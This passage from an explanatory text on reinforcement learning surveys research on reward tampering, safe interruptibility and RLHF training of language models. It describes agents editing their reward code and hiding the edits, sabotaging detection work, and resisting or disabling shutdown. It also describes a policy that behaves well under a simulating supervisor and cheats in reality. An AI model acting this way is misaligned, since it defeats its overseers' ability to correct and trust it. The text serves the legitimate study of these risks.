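Success at honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work switches once it is two thirds sure of the box, and one that averages 0.9 switches once it is 91% sure.

The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone because the box can only show it what it has programmed the box to show. Ring and Orseau call it the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But it would be little use to a designer who wants an agent to sell fish, because it only tries to learn.

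Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. An agent whose box already supplies the maximum reward has nothing left to gain, and can lose only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step is worth 100 in total. If there is a 1% chance after each step that someone switches the agent off permanently, the expected total falls to about 50, so removing that risk roughly doubles the agent's expected return. Ring and Orseau support most of their claims with argument instead of formal proof, and the survival result concerns an agent that already knows its environment.

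### Two ways to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguished two kinds of tampering that call for different remedies. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that turns information about the world into a number, or corrupts the human feedback that trains that program. *Input tampering* falsifies the information the program receives. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The circling bicycle exploited a badly written reward function without changing the function or falsifying its inputs.

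An agent has an incentive to tamper if it can and if doing so raises the reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from possible causes to their effects, and look for a path from an action, through the reward function or its inputs, to a later reward. The incentive can exist only if there is such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee it.

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function to +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. On two other squares, the agent can flip these values itself. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both values to +1 and delivers both kinds of object. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2, while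 the intended reward is 0.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a remedy he proposed while designing agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the states that a plan will lead to, then scores them all with the reward function it has now. If θₜ is the function in place at step t and θ₀ is the present one, the standard agent and the modified one maximize, respectively,

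R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + R(s₃; θ₀) + …

Suppose the current function gives 1 for each step of useful work, and the agent plans ten steps ahead without discounting. Working for all ten steps scores 10 under either formula. The agent could instead spend two steps rewriting the function to give 100 for each idle step, then idle for eight. That plan scores 800 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

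The agent will still choose its later actions using whatever function is in place then, and one version of the agent takes this into account when planning. A changed function would lead its future self to work towards something else, so it protects the present function, even from its designers. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other version plans as if it would follow the present function forever. It neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, so it ends up gathering diamonds. But it has no reason to seek out the user, so the correction depends on the user being on its route. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps and then having to clear them out.

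Q-learning and Sarsa may differ in this respect, because only Sarsa's target depends on what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, and that some forms of Sarsa may anticipate them.

The guarantee for the agent that ignores changes requires two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the score for a future state must not depend on which reward function the agent has by then. The first assumption fails if others can read the function, since the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The guarantee for the agent that anticipates changes requires a third assumption, that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function only to learn something from the user's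 reaction.

Another approach treats the right reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent would go straight to the user on the grid, because a correction helps it. It may also seek evidence in unwelcome ways, such as the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

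None of this prevents input tampering. In a second grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds over its own camera view, and its present reward function will give it reward for them. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has covered its camera doesn't believe there are more diamonds, so it gets no extra reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this approach needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler and worse accidents first, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

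The reward function must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), while the model that replaces it records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) calls the remedy unworkable in general because people can't write a perfect model of the world by hand. This claim is too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model. But they still need a reward function that can determine from the agent's internal state whether the task is done, which is a hard problem in itself for a large neural network.

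An agent that scores plans with its present function must also be able to apply that function to imagined states. A plain Q-learning agent can't do this, because it receives a number after each action and learns from it, regardless of what produced the number.

### When tampering acquires value

The TD error includes whatever reward the agent receives, so an altered reward affects the update in the same way as an unaltered one. But an update changes only the values of actions the agent has taken. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Working gives a reward of 1 per step, and pressing a button makes the reward counter record 10. At γ = 0.9, the agent has learned a value of 10 for working, and its value for pressing the button is still 0. If it always takes the action with the highest learned value, it will never press the button, however large the button's reward.

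With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, the agent presses the button by chance on one step in twenty. At a step size of 0.5, the first press has a target of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 and raises the button's entry to 9.5. The second raises it to 14.25, which is higher than the entry for working, so from then on the agent presses the button whenever it isn't exploring.

Tampering with a real system would probably take a longer sequence of actions. If it takes ten unusual actions in a row, each with a 5% chance of being chosen, random exploration completes the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. TD learning can pass value back from the last of those actions to the first, but only along steps the agent has taken. In practice, a simple learner may therefore never find an available tampering strategy. In theory, it must find any tampering that increases its reward, because the theorem that guarantees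 an optimal table requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

An agent with a model can work out the value of pressing the button without first pressing it by accident. If it can predict that the counter will read 10 after a press, it can calculate that pressing forever is worth 100. Shared parameters can have a similar effect, since an update that makes one kind of cheating more likely may also make the agent more likely to cheat in a way it has never tried.

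### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a widely read essay that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, that computation concerns rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the robot's tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot may later work out that pressing a button delivers reward. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button again and neglect the rubbish.

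Turner explains in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that his claim concerned policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. A Q-learning agent chooses actions by comparing predicted rewards, so it pursues reward more literally, though only within the limits of its estimates. Even a policy-gradient method might produce a network that has learned to predict reward and plan how to get it.

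*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion for sufficiently capable agents. In its main example, a display shows how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's reward might depend on the number on the display or on the number the camera reads. Both explanations fit the agent's experience equally well until it interferes with the camera's view. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Since the reward comes through the camera, the test will always favour the second explanation.

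Whether the test is worth making depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the display usually shows 0.8, and the agent expects to lose one step's reward if the camera explanation is wrong. If the explanation is right, the agent can get a reward of 1 on every step from then on. The test is then worth making if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of more than about 4% when γ = 0.99, or more than two thirds when γ = 0.5.

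The argument applies only to an agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, weighs the downsides of testing them sensibly, and has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation. The test must also have only small downsides, the intervention must be possible, and the agent must be able to outwit people who try to stop it. Cohen accepts in the essay that some agents will not meet these assumptions. An agent that has seen only chess boards would probably conclude that reward comes from winning at chess, because explaining it by a memory cell in a computer takes a far more complicated theory.

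*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, points out that even after the agent controls its camera, it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. It would then compete with people for energy, for much the same reason that Ring and Orseau's agent came to act for its own survival.

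Cohen also answered Turner directly, with the example of an agent that has to play many unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, test ideas about where the reward comes from, and act on the best one. Cohen regards this as deliberate pursuit of reward, and expects an agent that finds the strategy useful in games to consider it elsewhere. The argument doesn't quite settle the matter, though Cohen thinks it does, because a person can try to score points without wanting to edit the scoreboard, and an agent can model the source of its reward while caring about something else.

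Given how agents learn, the two sides may both be right, but about different agents. If an agent never tampered with its reward or reasoned about it during training, training couldn't strengthen either behavior. If it did reason about reward and this led to success, training strengthened that reasoning along with everything else. Turner now accepts that this makes language models a harder case than he assumed in 2022, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

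The answer affects what developers should protect. If an agent pursues the reward itself, securing the process that produces it is the most urgent safeguard. If the agent has acquired some other aim, developers won't discover that aim even by securing the reward process perfectly. A similar question arises about people and animals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx says that any account of reward in natural agents must identify something that is simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and that the agent also tries to achieve.

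### Evidence from language models

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could exploit, by means ranging from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it its first chance to edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the reward in 100,000 trials.

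In a later essay, Turner gives the count as 8 in 33,000, close to the number of cover-ups, and cites the rarity of tampering to support his view. Tampering was rare by either count, but the comparison with the untrained model also shows that learning to cheat in small ways made a more serious kind of cheating possible.

Turner argues that what people call reward hacking in recent models is nearly all gaming of the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, rather than an attempt to control the reward signal. The two can be hard to tell apart. A reader of his essay raised the case of a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another reader suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera. On that view, overwriting the timer is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering, and the model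 could do it without valuing reward for its own sake.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew could be exploited. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded.

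When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about appearing well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

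Preventing the cheating helped, as did using more varied situations in safety training. A third helpful measure, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model in an instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With this instruction, the model still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

This last result is hard to explain if the model simply learned to pursue reward. It cheated and was rewarded about as much with the instruction as without it, but its wider behaviour differed greatly. Sabotaging a research tool also earned no reward. The results fit Turner's account better, because what training strengthened seems to have depended on how the model interpreted cheating. Even if a model doesn't learn to pursue reward, being rewarded may teach it something worse. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and described the cheats in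 advance, so their figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

*Coding or Cheating?* found that frontier models were still exploiting their tests in 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that training systems to score well could end in an AI takeover, because models rewarded for high scores instead of for helping people may learn to game the grading. This is one researcher's judgement, and none of these experiments measures the chance of a takeover. His concern doesn't depend on whether Turner or Cohen is right, because a model can learn to deceive its graders without valuing the reward itself.

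## Learning under human interruption, from 2016

When an agent cheats or heads towards danger, a person can stop it. But the agent keeps learning, and the interruption becomes part of the experience it learns from. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to stay where nobody can stop it, or to disable the switch that stops it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people could repeatedly interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid being interrupted. They assumed that the reward function was correct, so that any bias would come from the interruptions.

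"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

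Some obvious remedies don't work. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records can create a new bias. If people stop a robot whenever a floor turns out to be slippery and then delete the record, the robot will learn that the floor is never slippery. Another idea is to switch off learning while the button is down. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that if the interruption also ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward in the trials that people cut short. While exploring, it may happen to lock a door or disable the operator, get a longer trial and more reward, and learn to repeat the action, all without knowing that a button exists. They proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulated world where it seems to go on earning reward.

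### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong left the agent's observations and rewards alone and changed its behaviour instead. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy that people have chosen for it, such as standing still or backing away from an edge. Let I(s) be 1 if people want to interrupt the agent in state s and 0 if they don't. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT the imposed one, the probability of taking action a in state s becomes

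θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. It is a setting of the agent and doesn't measure how often people press. Interruptions don't change the task's rewards or transition probabilities, so the learning algorithm receives the same kind of data as if the agent had followed a different policy for a while. Q-learning can already learn about one policy while following another.

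An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often people have stopped it, it ends up acting as though they never will again. Formally, at each moment take the situation that the interrupted agent has actually reached, and compare two values from there, both calculated without further interruptions: the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's own policy π. The agent passes if

V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

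with probability one. This must be possible for every choice of I and π_INT, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap averages zero in the long run.

Under this definition, the agent must ignore the fact that it will be interrupted. An agent that expected the interruptions and planned around them to maximize its reward would behave like the robot that stays indoors.

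### Two states and a button

Orseau and Armstrong show the conflict in a two-state task with γ = 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it can work for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0, and an interruption there forces it to stop.

Without interruptions, the best policy always moves and works. It earns 1 on every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose that people press the button whenever the agent is in state 2, and that the agent obeys half the time. The same policy is then worth less than

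1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The last term assumes a reward of 1 on every step after the second, so the true value is even lower. An agent that always stays in state 1 never reaches a state where it can be stopped, and its policy is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

Staying therefore earns the most reward for an agent that people interrupt, and it is the behaviour Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent. It also does not meet their definition, because the best uninterrupted policy from state 1 is worth 2 while staying is worth 1.8, and this gap never shrinks.

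Q-learning avoids this because of the maximum in its target. When the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, the target for moving is 1 plus half the largest entry in state 2's row, which is 2, the value of working. If someone then forces the agent to stop, the next update changes only the entry for stopping, which does earn nothing, so working keeps its value of 2. In state 1, the table settles at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for moving and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for staying, however often people press the button, so the agent keeps moving to state 2, where people can stop it.

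Sarsa's target uses the action that the agent actually takes next, which during an interruption is stopping. Once the agent always obeys, the target for moving is 1 plus half the value of stopping. Stopping earns no immediate reward, and whatever follows is worth at most 2 before discounting, so the value of stopping is at most 1. Moving is therefore worth at most 1.5, while staying is worth 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa still converges, but to values that include the effect of future interruptions, so the agent learns to stay in state 1.

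*Safe Sarsa* fixes this by changing one term in Sarsa's update. It draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even when someone has forced the agent to do something else. In state 2, the action drawn is then nearly always to work, and the entry for moving rises towards 2 again. Because the target no longer includes the interruption, the usual convergence argument for Sarsa applies, and the table converges to the same values for any θ.

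### Exploration that interruptions leave intact

Both guarantees depend on the conditions of the convergence theorem, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, and its random exploration must fade to zero.

Interruptions threaten the endless tries. If people always stop the agent in state 2 and it always obeys, it never works there and never learns what working is worth. This is why θ has to start below 1. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that is slow enough, in which n counts the visits to a state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1:

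ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The agent explores freely only when it is exploring and also ignores the button. With both constants at 1, the chance of this on the nth visit is 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows without limit. With ε = 1/n, which decays slowly enough for Sarsa without interruptions, the chance would be 1/n^1.5, and the expected number of free exploratory choices in the agent's whole life would be about 2.6.

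The drawback is that the agent sometimes ignores the button. With c′ = 1, it has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit to a state, and a one-in-a-hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration in proportion. Few operators would accept this risk near a real cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

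They also proved the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped because stopping reduces its reward.

### The objective behind the algorithm

Safe Sarsa passes the test even though it learns from its own policy, which is evidence against attributing the results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. That explanation was natural because off-policy Q-learning passes and on-policy Sarsa fails. Leike and colleagues used it to explain why their off-policy agent, Rainbow, ignored an off-switch that the on-policy A2C learned to disable.

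Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, gave a better account. They added one component to the Markov decision process, a rule P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability of each executed action when the agent's policy is π and the state is s. In the resulting *modified-action Markov decision process*, unlike in an ordinary one, the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose because of an interruption, a safety constraint, a faulty motor or damage to the agent. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

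Algorithms that find the same policy in an ordinary decision process can then come apart, depending on which equation they solve.

| Objective | Example | Next action used in the target | Modifications it takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards | All |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best in the table | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa, which has the same update as Safe Sarsa | The one the policy would choose | None |
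| Empirical policy value | Sarsa | The one actually executed | Later ones, but not the present one |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and shift towards those with the highest total reward. They can avoid a modification by finding policies that lead to states where it doesn't apply, for instance by disabling a switch, or policies that don't trigger it in the present state, for instance by looking harmless to a supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa only has an incentive to do the first. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, because P_A doesn't appear in the equations they solve.

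Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified task, provided that every action continues to be executed in every state. Ordinary Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. For example, a supervisor might intervene only when the policy is certain to take a particular action. That action has the highest value while its probability is below one, but once the policy always takes it, the interventions lower its value below another action's, so no policy is stable.

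### An overseer who runs a simulation

Their main experiment gives the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. The reward function has a flaw in both places. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

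Each method gave the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average returns below follow from the rules of the task.

| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
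| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaves well when the supervisor simulates it and cheats when it acts outside the simulation. It needed far more training than the other methods, but selecting policies by total reward was enough to produce this deception, even though the method has no model of the supervisor.

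Q-learning began with the intended behaviour because of how the program broke ties, then learned a policy with the worst return in the table. The supervisor caught it almost every time, but it never adapted. Langlois and Everitt argue that this failure is still preferable because it shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty. However, such an agent learns nothing from interruptions, so it keeps trying the bad action and being stopped until someone corrects the reward.

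### Blindness to damage

A method that ignores modifications to the agent's actions also ignores those the agent ought to avoid. Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in two of the gridworlds from 2017, one with an off-switch and a smaller version of one with whisky, where drinking the whisky makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off-switch, so no method got both right. Virtual Sarsa was also less steady than the theory suggests, as some runs switched between strategies late in training, probably because the step size was constant.

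An agent that ignores changes to its actions will ignore those caused by a broken motor as well as those made by a supervisor. For example, if a robot's route takes it through water that ruins its steering, Q-learning values the route as if the steering would still work.

A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by choosing which action to record. Suppose the robot tries to go left and something sends it right. If the robot records that it went right, the update ignores the change. If it records that it went left, it learns that going left is unreliable there and has a reason to avoid the cause. The designer could therefore record the executed action during interruptions and the intended action after damage. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor with the simulation.

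The same choice can accidentally undo the guarantee. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow was indifferent to the off-switch only after they changed their program to learn from the executed action instead of the action the agent had proposed.

### Interrupting one agent among several

When several agents learn in the same environment, one can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty, because the front car then keeps its speed. Adam still has full control of his brakes, but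 with Bob's car so close he no longer dares to use them, even on snow.

Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't prevent this. The original definition also no longer fits, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and several agents learning together may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that exploration never stops and that, given the current tables, state and action, the interruption probability doesn't affect any single update.

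Q-learning agents meet this requirement if they observe everyone's actions and keep a value for each combination, but not if they record only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only when they match, and people keep forcing one of them to choose 1. The other learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a reward, which is true only because of the interruptions. The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and to drop those steps from the records. Dropping them is safe here, unlike in the slippery floor case, because people decide to interrupt before the outcome of the step is known.

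### The reach of the guarantee

All these theorems concern agents that store values in a table, where interruptions change how often the agent updates an entry but not the value that the entry approaches. When states share parameters, the pattern of updates can change the values or make them diverge. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might overfit the states that interruptions push it into, and they leave this case open. Rainbow's indifference to the switch is encouraging, but it was shown in only one very small environment.

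The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the agent can always return to every state. They therefore cover interruptions that pause or divert the agent before it resumes learning, but not a permanent shutdown.

Even where the guarantee holds, it only makes the agent indifferent to interruption. A Q-learning agent has no reason to go out of its way to disable the button that interrupts it, but it will run over the button if that is the shortest route to its goal. It also has no reason to repair a broken button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, presented interruptibility as one piece of *corrigibility*, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it. Orseau and Armstrong also note that a robot switched off at two every night ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent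 that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it will not prepare.

An agent that predicts what its operator will do and plans for the most reward is maximising reward in Langlois and Everitt's sense, so it has every incentive that the evolution strategy had. To make such a planner ignore an event, designers have to change its reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one way, called *effective disbelief*. If the agent's reward is a fixed constant whenever a coin lands heads, its actions can't change its reward in that case, so it will bet on tails at any odds, as if heads were impossible. In the same way, a planner could treat a shutdown as impossible. But the method requires an event whose probability the agent can't influence, and the agent can influence a button press if it can lock the door to keep the operator out. The method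 also requires an accurate model of the world.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models, are the most important case the guarantee does not cover. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa kept selecting the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt did not explain this behaviour.

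*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests since 2025 in which some language models avoided being shut down during artificial tasks. Clearer instructions reduced the rate in these tests, often to zero.

Thorstad also discusses a recent attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train indifference directly. They rewarded deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds for being equally likely to choose a short or a long episode, and for collecting as many coins as possible within whichever length they got. The agents learned both nearly perfectly. In one grid, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown by three steps. An indifferent agent presses it half the time, so it still delays half its shutdowns. Thorstad objects to the lost performance, which has no upper limit. If the long episode offered 100 coins and the short one a single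 coin, the agent would collect 50.5 on average, even when its operators would have been happy to let it continue.

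## One reward for a whole answer from a language model, from 2022

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who train one by reinforcement learning treat the writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, when a program or another model scores the whole answer. Developers normally set γ to 1, so if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

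The delays can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Chenchen Zhang's 2026 survey of 69 papers, reports that answers take about 500 tokens for an easy school mathematics problem and an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on a hard competition. Agents that browse the web or repair software often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens before receiving a signal of success or failure.

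### Making good tokens more likely

Most developers use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's weights θ directly. After the model has written some answers, the program makes this change:

θ ← θ + α Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen token more likely. A is the *advantage*, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. The update makes the token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if a model chooses the first of two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and each token has its own adjustable score, one update with A = 1 and α = 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 0.36.

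Nobody knows the true advantage, so the program has to estimate it. The crudest estimate is the final reward. If right answers earned 11 and wrong ones 10, this would make every answer more likely, and the right ones would gain ground only slowly. Subtracting a *baseline* of 10.5 turns the two rewards into +0.5 and −0.5. The baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as it doesn't depend on the token chosen, because the average of ∇ log π over all possible tokens is zero:

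Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

A baseline removes only some of the noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that the noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. Their remedy is to estimate the advantage from a critic's TD errors:

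Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is the sum that TD(λ) uses to correct a state's value. With a low λ, the estimate relies heavily on the critic, while at λ = 1 a bad critic adds noise but no bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples don't remove it. They also show that the formula is a form of reward shaping. If the critic's values serve as the potential Φ, each shaped reward is a TD error.

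### The recipe with a critic

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Hired labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a *reward model* to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, the language model wrote answers of up to 1,000 tokens, and the reward model gave each complete answer one score.

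The critic had six billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. Its value estimates were used to compute the TD errors for the advantage, without discounting. The policy was updated with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has risen 20% above what it was when the model wrote the answer, PPO gives no further incentive to raise it.

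OpenAI also subtracted a small penalty at each token for drifting from the fine-tuned model, to stop the model from over-optimising the reward model's score, which was only a proxy. Doubling a token's probability lowered the reward by about 0.014. Labelers agreed about 73% of the time. When they ranked answers for training, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, an order that the final evaluation reversed. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

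### Dropping the critic

DeepSeek introduced a simpler method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

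| Right answers out of eight | Each token of a right answer | Each token of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The original formula also divides each answer's total by its length, so it penalizes a token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens a tenth as much as it would in one of 200.

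The method saves a lot of memory, because a critic is usually about as large as the model it judges. For a model with seven billion parameters, the critic takes 112 gigabytes. DeepSeek also doubted that a critic could become accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. It later used GRPO for a much larger model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that the doubt was justified. They tested whether a critic trained with PPO on mathematics problems could pick the best of five possible next steps, and identified the best step by sampling 256 continuations from each. For most of the training, the critic did little better than chance. It still looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variation in returns. It could probably achieve that by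 telling easy problems from hard ones, which is little help in choosing the next step.

GRPO gives every step in an answer equal credit. If a model makes an error on the third line of its reasoning, corrects it on the tenth and reaches the right answer, GRPO makes the error and the correction more likely by the same amount. It also makes sound steps less likely when a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Any misconduct that the scorer misses in a rewarded answer gets +1.73 along with the rest. Learning to cheat this way can lead to wider misbehaviour, as Anthropic found in 2025.

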